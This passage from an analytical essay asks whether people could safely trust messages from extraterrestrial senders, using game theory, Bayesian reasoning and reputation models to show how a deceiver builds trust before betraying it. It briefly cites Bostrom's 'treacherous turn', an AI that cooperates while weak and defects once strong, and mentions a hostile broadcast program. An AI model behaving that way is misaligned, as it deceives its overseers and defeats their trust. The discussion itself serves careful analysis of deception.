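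In the opening chapter of *Extraterrestrial Altruism* (Vakoch, 2014), a collection of essays, Harrison draws on evidence from human history. One study he cites found that 4 per cent of people lived in democracies in 1840 and 57 per cent in 2000. Another found no wars between democracies in its sample. Harrison also relies on the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that violence of all kinds has declined, though Cooper notes that many academics dispute it. Harrison concludes that warlike, authoritarian societies tend not to last, so aliens are more likely to be peaceful, though some could still be dangerous.

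Many countries have become less democratic since 2000, but a bigger problem with this evidence is that an alien democracy might not see humans as the kind of beings it negotiates with. Democracies do fight dictatorships. According to Harrison, they avoid fighting one another partly because each knows that the other prefers to negotiate.

*A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025) suggests that a slow process like natural selection has acted on whole civilizations. Selection among early humans favoured aggression, but over much longer periods, peaceful civilizations may have outlasted those that destroyed themselves. However, selection can favour only traits that affect survival, and a civilization's attitude to aliens can't have affected its survival if it has never met any.

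Borisenko (2026) argues in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that cooperative civilizations should outlast hostile ones. A civilization that founds colonies around other stars soon loses control of them, and any planet without allies is vulnerable to a hostile neighbour. Civilizations that cooperate can defend one another, which should leave hostility "only as a rare statistical anomaly". They would also need to be honest, because they couldn't physically check each other's reports. Borisenko rejects Hawking's comparison of alien contact to Columbus's arrival in the Americas, partly because shipping anything home from another star would use more resources than it was worth.

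This explains why members of such a network would treat one another well, but they would have less reason to treat us well, because humanity could add almost nothing to their defence. They might even see us as a danger. One reason Borisenko gives for settling new planets is to limit the number of places where hostile civilizations could evolve. According to the paper, the network's rare misfits also include a young civilization that thinks it is alone and starts expanding carelessly, and humans could fit that description. The argument about shipping doesn't apply to a sender that uses radio to get people to do its work here.

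Nobody has detected this network. Borisenko thinks that it almost certainly has a member within 100 light years, and that we have missed its laser beacon because the beacon might shine for only about a day every ten years.

### Living within limits

The next argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no other civilization has reached us if the galaxy contains any. By one calculation, a civilization could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years if its ships travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and its colonies sent out colonies of their own. That is a small fraction of the age of the galaxy's disc, which is about 10 billion years old.

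Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that a civilization that keeps multiplying its use of resources eventually runs short and collapses, as some human societies have done. The surviving civilizations would then be those that grow slowly, and perhaps the remnants of those that collapsed. Baum and colleagues infer that a civilization we met would be less likely to destroy us. It would have learned to manage its own resources, so it might have no need for ours.

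*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that the Sustainability Solution treats a whole family of colonies as one unit. Each colony could collapse while the number of colonies kept growing. For example, if every colony founded an average of 1.5 others before it collapsed, the twentieth generation would contain more than 3,000 colonies. The Sustainability Solution also needs a mechanism that makes fast-growing civilizations collapse every time, but human civilizations have collapsed repeatedly without stopping humanity's overall growth.

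Baum and colleagues note two exceptions to their reassuring conclusion. A civilization that had collapsed and recovered might start expanding again. Another might expand at the fastest rate it could sustain and take whatever it reached, including Earth.

Even a civilization that stayed at home might want something other than raw materials, such as safety or converts. If it had to conserve its own resources, it might also have a special reason to send a message persuading people on Earth to do the work with theirs.

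### Does concern for others widen?

Animals often help their relatives, who share their genes, and sometimes trade favours, but they help unrelated strangers for nothing far less often. Cooper argues that neither of the first two kinds of help fits interstellar contact well. Aliens would not be our relatives unless life had spread between the stars, and a civilization that did us a favour might wait centuries for a return, if it got one at all.

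In the foreword to Vakoch's collection, the astronomer Frank Drake is more hopeful. He argues that every planet large enough for life is nearly round, so its surface and resources are limited. Living things therefore compete, and on Earth this competition has produced altruism in many species. But two of his examples, penguins that shelter their chicks and birds that fight off predators to feed their young, are of parents caring for their offspring, the kind of altruism least likely to include us.

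Brin agrees that pure altruism is rare in nature, but he thinks people can learn it. Many people today rush to save stranded whales, whereas for most of history they would have come for the meat. Brin attributes the change to people understanding that whales are fellow mammals and no longer needing to eat them. He adds that some cultures have not made this change, and that our admiration for altruism may come from our origins as cooperative apes. Male bears often kill cubs, for example, and intelligent bears might have written great literature praising the practice.

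An advanced civilization would probably know a lot about us and have no need to eat us, which is a reason for hope. But wealth makes kindness easier without guaranteeing it. Rich countries, for example, protect whales but also slaughter billions of chickens a year.

Other contributors to Vakoch's collection, whose chapters Harrison summarizes, disagree about what a technological species would be like. Jerome Barkow argues that it must be social, because advanced technology takes cooperation and shared knowledge, but that it might distrust us if it had once competed with another intelligent species. Raybeck warns that hunting is one route to intelligence, because predators have to find and trap their prey. Abhik Gupta is more hopeful, pointing out that people care even about mountains and rivers, which can't repay them. Mark Lupisella is also hopeful. He thinks technology and social norms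 make caring less of a sacrifice, so concern could eventually extend to all beings on principle.

Panov (2015), in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, bases his optimism about older civilizations on restraint rather than plenty. He thinks technological civilizations face several crises at once at about our stage, when their weapons and use of resources outgrow their self-control. To survive, they must develop strong cultural limits on destructive technology. Panov calls these limits humanism, although he includes laws, fines and prisons among them. He argues that a civilization could hardly apply such limits only to itself, and he calls their extension to other civilizations exo-humanism.

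His examples come from space exploration. Engineers sterilize spacecraft bound for Mars to protect any life there. In 2003 NASA destroyed its Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere so that it couldn't carry microbes to the moon Europa. Marina Bai sued NASA in a Moscow court for the moral damage caused by its plan to crash a probe into a comet.

The court rejected her claim, and NASA hit the comet. Scientists also have a selfish reason to sterilize spacecraft, since they don't want to find bacteria from Earth when they search Mars for life. More importantly, the laws and prisons that stop a civilization from destroying itself needn't protect anyone else. Panov also doesn't claim to know that any civilizations have survived these crises, only that any survivors must have developed such restraint.

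### Would intelligent beings agree about right and wrong?

Some people think sufficiently intelligent beings would arrive at the same morality wherever they lived. Harrison says every human culture has some version of the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated. He suspects societies on many worlds would find it useful. Kant expected agreement because he thought morality binds every rational being, human or not.

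The philosopher David Hume argued that reason helps us get what we want but can't by itself tell us what to want. If he was right, a civilization could become more intelligent without becoming kinder. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that advanced civilizations need not share values, and that rational artificial intelligence might widen their differences.

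Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The optimists are right about contact only if there are moral truths for a civilization to discover and it acts on them. A civilization that discovered such truths might not act on them, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. The Golden Rule is weaker evidence for the optimists than it looks, because it spread among people who could usually repay each other's kindness or cruelty. A sender far more powerful than we are might never have dealt with anyone like us who could repay it.

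### Altruists who might sacrifice us

The true morality, if there is one, might also not favour humanity. Suppose a civilization values every life equally and could use our planet's resources to support 100 billion of its own people instead of 8 billion humans. If it cares only about the total number of lives, it should replace us. It could also deceive us first without guilt if the lie helped.

Baum and colleagues call an ethic universalist if it gives the same things equal value whichever civilization has them. In *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, Baum (2010) explores what could happen if one or both sides held such an ethic. In *The Ethics of Outer Space*, Baum considers how humanity should act. If we judge actions only by their consequences, it might be best for humanity to defer to a more advanced civilization, or even to end itself to make room for it.

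Baum and colleagues also imagine a universalist civilization that values civilizations for their own sake. It sees how quickly we are changing our planet, doubts that we will stop, and destroys us to protect the others. They note that some people already argue that nature would be better off with far fewer humans, or none.

Alien missionaries could be dangerous for a similar reason, since they might harm us while sincerely believing they were helping. In 1562 the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa burned Maya books in Yucatán and had many Maya people tortured because he believed he was saving their souls.

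People might therefore be safer with a sender that cared little about them but kept its promises on principle than with one that cared a great deal and would do anything for the greater good.

### Who would make contact?

Even if most civilizations were kind, the one that contacted us might not be typical. Astronomers often discover unusual objects first. The first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the dense remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 do. About a third of the stars visible to the naked eye are evolved giants, although fewer than 1 per cent of all stars are.

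In *The Eschatian Hypothesis*, Kipping (2025) expects the first civilization we detect to be unusual. We can see a source 10,000 times as bright from 100 times as far away, and so throughout a million times as much space. If only one civilization in a million were that bright at any given time, we would be about as likely to detect a bright one first as a quiet one. Kipping thinks the bright ones may often be in crisis, since a global nuclear war would be the brightest thing humanity could produce. A civilization in its last days might make sincere promises but not survive to keep them.

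Drake thinks this kind of selection could work in our favour. Earth is becoming fainter as cable and satellites replace million-watt television transmitters, and other civilizations have probably gone through the same change. If so, we would hear mainly from those that spent resources on being noticed, and Drake expects those civilizations to be altruists.

But a civilization might build a transmitter for reasons other than altruism. Cooper suggests that it might want to spread a religion or say farewell before it dies out. A civilization that wanted people to do something for it would have a more practical reason to transmit. Turchin's program, which makes its victims broadcast copies of it, is an extreme case.

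The sender might not speak for its whole civilization. Gilster imagines a second message arriving a few days after the first, telling us to disregard the first and talk to the second sender instead. Cooper would welcome this, since we would at least learn that the aliens disagreed. If only one message arrived, we might never find out that most of the sender's civilization opposed it.

As with Turchin's captured civilizations, the mix of senders could be very different from the mix of civilizations. If 10 per cent of civilizations would betray us, their share among those that contact us depends on how likely they are to make contact:

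| How likely a treacherous civilization is to make contact, compared with a fair one | Share of senders that are treacherous |
|---|---|
| A hundredth as likely | 0.1% |
| Equally likely | 10% |
| A hundred times as likely | 92% |

### An estimate from human invasions

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, made one of the few attempts to quantify the danger. Using human behaviour as a guide, he counted 158 invasions by 51 countries between 1915 and 2022. He multiplied each country's share of the invasions by its share of the world's military spending. The United States, for example, carried out 14 invasions, or 8.9 per cent of the total, and accounted for 38 per cent of the spending, which gives 3.4 per cent. He added up these figures and divided by 195, the number of countries in the world, to estimate a 0.026 per cent chance that humanity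 would invade an inhabited planet.

Caballero then assumed that this chance would keep falling by 1.15 per cent a year, as the frequency of invasions has done over the past 50 years. He expects that in about 260 years humanity will use some 300 times as much energy as it does now and be able to reach nearby stars. By then, the chance would be 0.0014 per cent. Multiplying this by an upper estimate of 15,785 civilizations in the galaxy gives 0.22 malicious ones.

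The first step uses each country's share of all invasions, so its result would be the same if every country had invaded ten times as often. It therefore doesn't measure how often humans invade. Countries actually started about three invasions every two years, so it would be hard to treat 0.026 per cent as humanity's chance of invading anyone.

Caballero also calculates a 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent chance that a planet we send a message to has a malicious civilization. Dividing 0.22 by his figure of 40 billion habitable planets gives a chance a hundred times smaller. He says the danger is far lower than that of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, but he compares the risk from one message with the yearly risk from asteroids.

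Correcting the arithmetic wouldn't make the estimate useful. The chance per message is tiny mainly because Caballero assumes that almost all habitable planets have no civilization, and that assumption stops mattering once somebody has contacted us. His data start in 1915, so they leave out most of the colonial conquests, which resemble contact between unequal civilizations more than most modern wars do. The recent decline in invasions may be partly due to nuclear weapons and alliances, which make attacking riskier, and a sender might not have to worry about either. A sender could also betray its human helpers without invading anyone.

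### What to assume before contact

Nobody knows how common treacherous civilizations are, or how much more or less likely they are than honest ones to make contact, so neither a precise probability nor very high confidence in either direction is defensible. It seems reasonable to start by treating an honest sender and a treacherous one as serious possibilities, and to plan for both.

The arguments for benevolence still have some value. An old civilization has probably learned to control its own conflicts, and it may well be rich enough to be kind with little sacrifice. Slight concern for humans is therefore more plausible than great generosity, so a promise that is easy to keep deserves more trust than one that demands a lot. The sender's friendly behaviour should raise that trust only to the extent that a treacherous sender would be likely to behave differently.

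## What friendly behaviour can prove about intentions

Suppose a sender has answered our questions honestly for years, and people have come to trust it. Their expectations of it then depend on the kind of trust they have. The philosopher Annette Baier starts *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) from the fact that people can't always guard the things they care about, such as a stamp collection, and so have to leave them in the hands of others. In *Trust*, a later set of lectures, she says that this involves believing in the other person's goodwill and competence. Kant's neighbours could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they were relying on his routine rather than his goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain someone may rely on them but do not trust them.

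The political scientist Russell Hardin defined trust in a way that does not require goodwill. In a passage quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, he explains that if I trust you, I expect you to look after my interests for the sake of your own. You have a reason to do so because "you value the continuation of our relationship".

While the work is under way, people could trust a sender in Hardin's sense even if it cared nothing for them. That trust would lose its basis once they finished and the sender no longer needed the relationship. To feel safe after that, they would need reason to believe in its goodwill or its respect for promises, but most of their evidence would come from the time when it needed them.

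### The trouble with a good record

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. An eighteenth-century rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggests how confident the chicken might have been. If we start with no idea how likely something is, and it then happens on each of n days, the chance that it will happen the next day is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 days of meals, the chicken would be 99 per cent sure of another, and its confidence would keep rising until the day it was killed.

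Laplace's rule assumes that the cause of the meals stays the same. The chicken's mistake was to count meals without asking why anyone would provide them. People feed chickens they keep as pets, but they also feed chickens they plan to eat, and perhaps feed those more generously.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes account of this. If F means that the sender is friendly, D that it is a deceiver, and E is something it does, then

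P(F given E) = P(E given F) × P(F) / [P(E given F) × P(F) + P(E given D) × P(D)].

Suppose people start out 90 per cent sure that the sender is friendly. It then sends a valuable gift, which friendly senders always do and deceivers do 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, people should now be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 90.5 per cent, sure. An act that deceivers rarely perform would make much more difference.

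| What the sender does | Share of friends that do this | Share of deceivers that do this | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the gift | 100% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Performs the more revealing act | 80% | 5% | 99.3% |
| Has the chance to perform it and doesn't | 20% | 95% | 65.5% |

The starting figure of 90 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody knows how common treacherous senders are. If people started at 50 per cent, the gift would raise the figure to about 51 per cent and the revealing act to about 94 per cent.

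Even a long record of friendly acts may be no better as evidence than a single one. If a deceiver sends a first gift because its plan calls for gifts, it will send nine more as well, and confidence should stay at 90.5 per cent after all ten.

### Kind words and expensive gifts

A declaration of goodwill is usually cheap talk, meaning the speaker gives up nothing by making it and a dishonest speaker can make it as easily as an honest one. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. In his lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) stresses the model's main assumption, that what each side gains or loses depends on the facts and on what the listener does, but not on the message itself.

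Such messages can still be informative if the two sides want roughly the same thing. Suppose the best size of a reactor for humanity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The sender knows the best size but wants the reactor to be 0.1 larger. People know this, so they wouldn't believe an exact figure, but they could believe a vague one. In the standard version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the most the sender can credibly tell them is whether the best size is below or above 0.3. People who hear "below" choose 0.15, the middle of that range, and people who hear "above" choose 0.65. If the best size is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. If the best size is smaller, the sender prefers 0.15, and if it is larger, the sender prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted the reactor to be larger by 0.25 or more, nothing it said about the size would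 be believable.

People wouldn't know how far an unknown civilization's aims differed from their own, and this uncertainty makes things harder for honest senders too. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants, and who worries about seeming biased only because the listener might then ignore future advice. This adviser may give false advice to avoid sounding like someone with bad motives, and if reputation matters enough, the listener learns nothing from the advice. A friendly civilization might think, for example, that humanity should get rid of its nuclear weapons, but keep quiet because a would-be conqueror would recommend the same thing. It would be more likely to keep quiet if people had decided in advance to distrust any sender that mentioned disarmament.

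A costly signal is more convincing than cheap talk because a pretender would lose too much by imitating it. *Signaling Games* (2007) compares a doctor's diploma, a celebrity's endorsement and a message from a friend. A doctor who forged a diploma would risk heavy penalties, and a manufacturer has to pay the celebrity, whose reputation may suffer if the product is bad. Leaving a message takes almost no effort, and the friend can say anything. An interstellar sender's statements are like the friend's message, except that people have no earlier friendship with the sender to help them judge whether the statements are true.

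Michael Spence worked out the economics of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be able and 1 to everyone else. A course of study takes effort worth 0.75 from an able worker and 1.5 from a less able one. The certificate raises a worker's pay by 1, so only able workers gain by taking the course, and employers can treat the certificate as proof of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail works in a similar way, because only a healthy bird can survive with such a burden. Many biologists were sceptical until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 in which such signals stay reliable because they burden weaker animals more.

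In these models, a gift's value to the recipient is not evidence of the giver's intentions. A cure for cancer would be one of the most valuable gifts humanity ever received, but a civilization that already had one would only need to transmit a file. That might take a few days, and it would keep its own copy. If it stood to gain 100 units from deceiving us and gave up 0.01 units to send the file, we would learn almost nothing about its intentions from the gift.

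Even a gift that was a real sacrifice might not prove good intentions, because a deceiver could regard it as an investment and might be willing to give up more than a friend would. Suppose our trust is worth 1 to a civilization that mildly wishes us well, and 100 to one that wants our planet. Giving up something worth 50 to win that trust would make sense only for the second. If slight concern for humans is more common than great generosity, an extravagant gift could be a reason for suspicion.

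### Why an enemy might tell the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone deciding whether to trust a partner whose motives are unknown. The partner can show that it is reliable only through its actions, such as giving accurate information or doing useful favours. Honest and dishonest partners therefore both have a reason to build a good reputation, until the time comes for the dishonest ones to "cash in". *Honestly Dishonest* describes the two possible partners as a friend, who wants what the listener wants, and an enemy, who wants the opposite but may tell the truth to look like a friend.

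A simplified version has four rounds, with stakes of 1, 2, 4 and 100. In each round the sender gives advice, and people follow it until some of it turns out to be bad, after which they stop listening. Good advice earns people the stake, and bad advice loses them the same amount. An enemy's payoff is the opposite of theirs. Since an enemy can lie only once, it must choose in which round to do so.

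| Round of the lie | Enemy's gain from it | Enemy's losses from earlier honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 7 | 93 |

How much an honest record proves depends on the stakes still to come. Here the stake rises to 100 in the fourth round, so the enemy waits until then to lie. A friend would also have been honest in the first three rounds, so people who started out 90 per cent sure the sender was a friend are still 90 per cent sure when the fourth begins. If the last stake were only 5, waiting for it would leave the enemy with a loss of 2. The enemy would therefore lie earlier, and three honest rounds would be evidence of friendship.

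People could see all this and still reasonably go ahead. With a 90 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, they would gain 80 on average. But a betrayal might destroy much more than honest advice could provide. If they stood to lose 1,000 at the same odds, they would lose 10 on average, and they would need to be at least 90.9 per cent sure of the sender to go ahead. The gift in the earlier example, which raised their confidence to 90.5 per cent, wouldn't be enough, but the revealing act would.

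*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example, based on work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in which good behaviour is sometimes informative. A board has to fill a post, such as the chair of a trade union club, for each of five terms. One candidate is dull but safe, and is worth 0.5 to the board. The other is more efficient, and is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy but 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he shares its aims, so for a single term it would choose the dull candidate.

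Salonen and Wiberg describe an outcome over five terms in which the board appoints the efficient candidate for the first four. Even if he secretly opposes the board, he follows its policy for three terms to keep the job. The board's confidence in him stays at one in three during those terms, because he would have behaved the same way whatever his aims. An opposed candidate rebels half the time in the fourth term and always in the last. If the candidate behaves well in the fourth term, the board's confidence rises to one in two, because an opponent might have rebelled.

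The board benefits from its ignorance for most of this time, since even an opponent works hard for it. People might likewise get decades of excellent medicine from a civilization that meant to betray them. They would gain overall if they could stop before the last round, but the civilization might be the only one to know which round that was.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of reputation, a player typically builds trust before exploiting it, which then destroys the trust. They study a spy who sits on secret information to appear ignorant, so that the target becomes less careful. A sender could similarly pretend not to understand our broadcasts, then listen while governments openly discussed how to deal with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the case where an artificial intelligence cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong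 enough to get what it wants.

The four-round example assumes that people recognize a lie once they have acted on it, which gives them an advantage. Morris mentions a version of Sobel's model in which even honest advisers are sometimes wrong. A reactor might fail because of a mistranslation, for example. If honest advice failed one time in ten, and people thought a deceiver's advice would certainly have failed on that occasion, one failure would lower their confidence that the sender was honest from 90 per cent to 47 per cent. The sender could then apologize and try again.

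### Starting small

One remedy is to begin with requests that could do little harm and move on to larger ones only if all goes well. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson analysed partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other's character, the two agree on how the stakes will grow, and either can betray the other at any time. He found that these partnerships generally start small, and that trustworthy partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

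Starting small works partly because treacherous partners are often impatient. Suppose a betrayal wins whatever is at stake in the current round, and the stake is about to rise from 10 to 11. A deceiver that values a gain in the next round at 80 per cent of the same gain now would count the 11 as 8.8, so it would take the 10. People would lose 10, but they would learn that their partner was treacherous before they risked 1,000. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reports that James Andreoni and colleagues found experimental support for the idea. When the players could set the stakes themselves, they chose to start small.

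Atakan and colleagues' own model is closer to the problem of how much to tell a sender about Earth. One side has information, and the other side acts on it and may have a hidden bias of size b. If b is greater than a half, the best arrangement for both sides is to multiply the stakes by 4b² in every round. With a bias of 1, the stakes over four rounds would be in the proportions 1, 4, 16 and 64. At this rate of growth, the biased side is always indifferent between behaving well and taking what it wants. A larger possible bias requires a smaller start and faster growth, because the biased side needs a bigger future reward to keep behaving well.

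The remedy has less effect on a patient sender. A sender that valued a payoff in the next round at 99 per cent of the same payoff now would value the 11 at 10.89 and wait. A civilization that had spent thousands of years transmitting before anyone answered might well be that patient. People might not be patient enough to keep testing it. If the sender were 50 light years away and each test required a question and an answer, ten tests would take a thousand years.

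The decisive step may also be impossible to divide. People could build a tenth of a reactor, or a whole one on the Moon, but they can't run a tenth of an artificial intelligence to see whether the rest would be friendly. Splitting the final stake of 100 into steps, each not much larger than the one before, would give a deceiver less reason to wait until the last step to cheat. If that isn't possible, people will have tested the sender only at stakes of 1, 2 and 4, and will have to guess how it would behave at 100.

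### The fact that nobody has destroyed us

Some people think we already have good evidence about any aliens close enough to hurt us. de Magalhães (2015), in *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, suggests using ordinary radio and television stations to invite any civilization that is secretly watching Earth to reply. He argues that this would be safe because a civilization able to reach the solar system has probably "chosen not to destroy us yet", which suggests that it leans towards cooperation, and because an invitation wouldn't reveal our location to a civilization that is already listening. He accepts that such a civilization could still be malevolent.

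Our survival can count as evidence about another civilization's intentions, even though we could never have observed our own destruction. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

De Magalhães's argument, like Korhonen's about ancient civilizations, is mainly evidence against aliens who want to exterminate us, not against those who want to use us. Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for more than 2 billion years, so exterminators would have had plenty of time to act. Suppose that visitors are equally likely to be friends, exterminators or users, and that exterminators would have left us alone until now only 1 per cent of the time, while friends and users would always have done so, the users perhaps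 because they were waiting for us to become useful. Our survival then raises the probability of friends from 33 per cent to just under 50 per cent, but it raises the probability of users by the same amount, so it doesn't help us tell the two apart.

A hostile civilization might also spare us out of caution. Korhonen calculates the chance that an attacking civilization would be attacked in return. To avoid retaliation, the attacker has to find all the important targets, hit them, permanently destroy its victims' ability to strike back, and be right that no third civilization will step in. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. At those odds, a hostile civilization might well leave us alone, and perhaps look for a less risky way to get what it wanted.

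The argument also does not apply to a distant sender that can only transmit, because such a sender has never had the power to attack us and so has not chosen to spare us.

De Magalhães's invitation might be useful to a deceiver. He proposes saying in it that humanity is in more danger than ever and may need help to survive. This information would help an honest civilization, but it would also show a dishonest one which offer we would find hardest to refuse.

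### They would have to wonder about us

An advanced civilization would also struggle to judge our intentions. Korhonen points out that one afraid of hostile neighbours might set a trap by imitating the signals of a primitive civilization and waiting to see who attacks. A civilization listening to our broadcasts couldn't rule out such a trap. Even if the broadcasts were genuine, a listener could misread them and underestimate us. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who approaches a modern seaside resort, sees the sails of the pleasure boats and decides that they are no match for his war galleon. Over interstellar distances, little short of a physical visit could confirm that anyone's intentions were peaceful.

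Korhonen sees this mainly as good news, because a hostile civilization that suspects a trap has a reason not to attack. But it also makes friendly behaviour harder to interpret, because a deceiver that thought it might be dealing with someone much stronger would act friendly until it had ruled that out.

Fear could also make a friendly sender refuse to reveal where it lives or to share technology that we could use against it. Suppose that only 20 per cent of friendly senders would perform the revealing act from the earlier example, instead of 80 per cent, while the figure for deceivers stays at 5 per cent. If a sender performed the act, people's confidence that it was friendly would still rise from 90 to 97 per cent. If it didn't, their confidence would fall only to 88 per cent, so a guarded answer would be weak evidence of deception.

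### Acts that a deceiver would avoid

The most informative acts, whether or not they are generous, are those that would be easy for a friend but would spoil a deceiver's plan. Suppose a sender explains how to search its reactor design for hidden functions and how to shut the reactor down, and that this would cut a deceiver's chance of success from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. An honest sender would lose nothing by giving the same explanation, because the builders would have nothing to find. The explanation therefore meets Spence's condition that a signal must be more of a burden to a pretender, without requiring an honest sender to waste anything.

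Acts that leave people less dependent on the sender are also informative about its intentions. The sender could teach the chemistry behind a medicine, so that any competent laboratory could make and change it, or it could supply a sealed machine that made the medicine and that nobody on Earth could repair. Both would save the same number of lives at first. But a sender that planned to subjugate people would want them to need the machine, and teaching them the chemistry would give up that control.

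A sender could also make its offer easier to refuse. It might advise people to wait a century before building anything, to share the plans with every country instead of one, or never to run a program from space, including its own. A deceiver would have good reasons to avoid giving such advice. Waiting would give people time to discover the trick, and if every country had the plans, no government would need to rush to build the reactor before its rivals found out. A deceiver would want to set a deadline or ask for secrecy, although an honest sender might do so too if it was warning of a danger that was real and close.

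If the sender provides the medical knowledge before people start work on the relay station, it can't withhold that knowledge afterwards. But this is only weak evidence of good intentions, because a sender that wanted the station for some harmful purpose would also readily provide the knowledge first, especially if it only had to send a file.

Deceivers would presumably know which acts reassured people and would look for ways to imitate them without giving up anything important. The instructions for searching the reactor might omit the one part that mattered, or the switch might turn off everything except the dangerous function. An act is good evidence only if people can tell that it makes them safer, which may be difficult when the sender understands the machine much better than they do.

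How much these acts reveal also depends on whether the sender needs people to agree. Visitors with overwhelming force could teach us to refuse, encourage us to take our time and wish us well in our independence, and still take whatever they wanted later. A sender that can only transmit depends on our agreement, so it puts its whole plan at risk if it helps us say no. The same advice is therefore much better evidence of good intentions when it comes from a distant star than from a fleet in orbit.

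## Whether a weaker mind can protect itself from a stronger one

If people ignored every message, no sender, however clever, could talk them into a mistake, but they would also lose whatever an honest sender had to offer. In theory they can do better by listening to messages but acting on them only when it seems worth the risk. Whether this works depends on how much they know about senders and how well they reason.

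### When listening can't hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can get relevant information for free should get it before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Whatever you learn, you can still do what you would have done without it, so you change your plan only if another one now looks better. In symbols, if P(m) is the probability of receiving message m, and V(a, m) is the expected value of act a once you have received it, then

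Σ P(m) × max V(a, m) ≥ max Σ P(m) × V(a, m),

where the sums run over messages and each maximum is over acts. On the left, you choose the best act for each message. On the right, you choose a single act for all of them.

Suppose human engineers have designed a reactor that they think is 70 per cent likely to be safe. A safe reactor is worth 10 and a dangerous one −30, so the expected value of building it is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. Not building it is worth 0, so they would not build it on their own estimate. But they can first ask a sender that knows whether the reactor is safe. An honest sender tells the truth, and a treacherous one always says the reactor is safe.

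If half of all senders are treacherous, the engineers will hear "safe" 85 per cent of the time, and the reactor will then be 82 per cent likely to be safe. Building it is worthwhile above 75 per cent, so they build it, and on average they gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.15 × 30, or 2.5, by asking. If 90 per cent of senders are treacherous, hearing "safe" raises the probability only to 72 per cent, so the engineers ignore the advice and get 0, as they would have without asking.

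Good's result concerns averages, so a tip can still mislead you in a particular case, as Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now*. When half of the senders are treacherous, the engineers build a dangerous reactor 15 per cent of the time, but it is still reasonable for them to ask.

Game theorists reach a similar conclusion about cheap talk. When the two sides want opposite things, a message that helped the listener would hurt the sender, so the sender does better to send something uninformative. According to Crawford (2019) in *Deceived while Rational?*, the listener in equilibrium therefore ignores the message and is no worse off than if it had never arrived. A cleverer liar gains nothing, because in equilibrium the listener already knows how each kind of sender behaves.

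### When free information does harm

Good's proof assumes that getting the information does no harm in itself. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a crime novel, which you would no longer enjoy if you found out who the villain was. The culture shock that some writers expect from contact would be a similar harm, since people can't unlearn what they have heard. Running a program to find out what it does can also do harm, because the program may act.

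Others may also respond to your looking. In another of Schwarz's examples, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes differently depending on whether she expected you to look out the window. On one standard theory of rational choice, you can expect a dollar if you don't look and only 50 cents if you do. Similarly, a country that decoded a harmless message might provoke an attack by a rival that feared what it had learned.

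Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. An unmarked clock has one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and at a glance you can tell where it points only to within one position. You may buy a bet on odd numbers or a bet on even numbers. Each costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, so before looking you would buy neither. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads you to buy the losing bet.

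The example works only if you can't tell exactly what your own evidence is. If you could, you would realize that the hand must be at the middle of the three positions. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be unsure of their own evidence in this way. But people reading an alien language might well be unsure exactly what they had learned, and a sender that understood their uncertainty could exploit it.

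Good's proof also needs exact probabilities, but people might estimate only a range, such as that 10 to 90 per cent of senders are treacherous. When people reason with ranges, some decision rules allow them to refuse free evidence, and others require them to refuse it. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, prefer the rules that only allow refusal.

### How a listener gets duped

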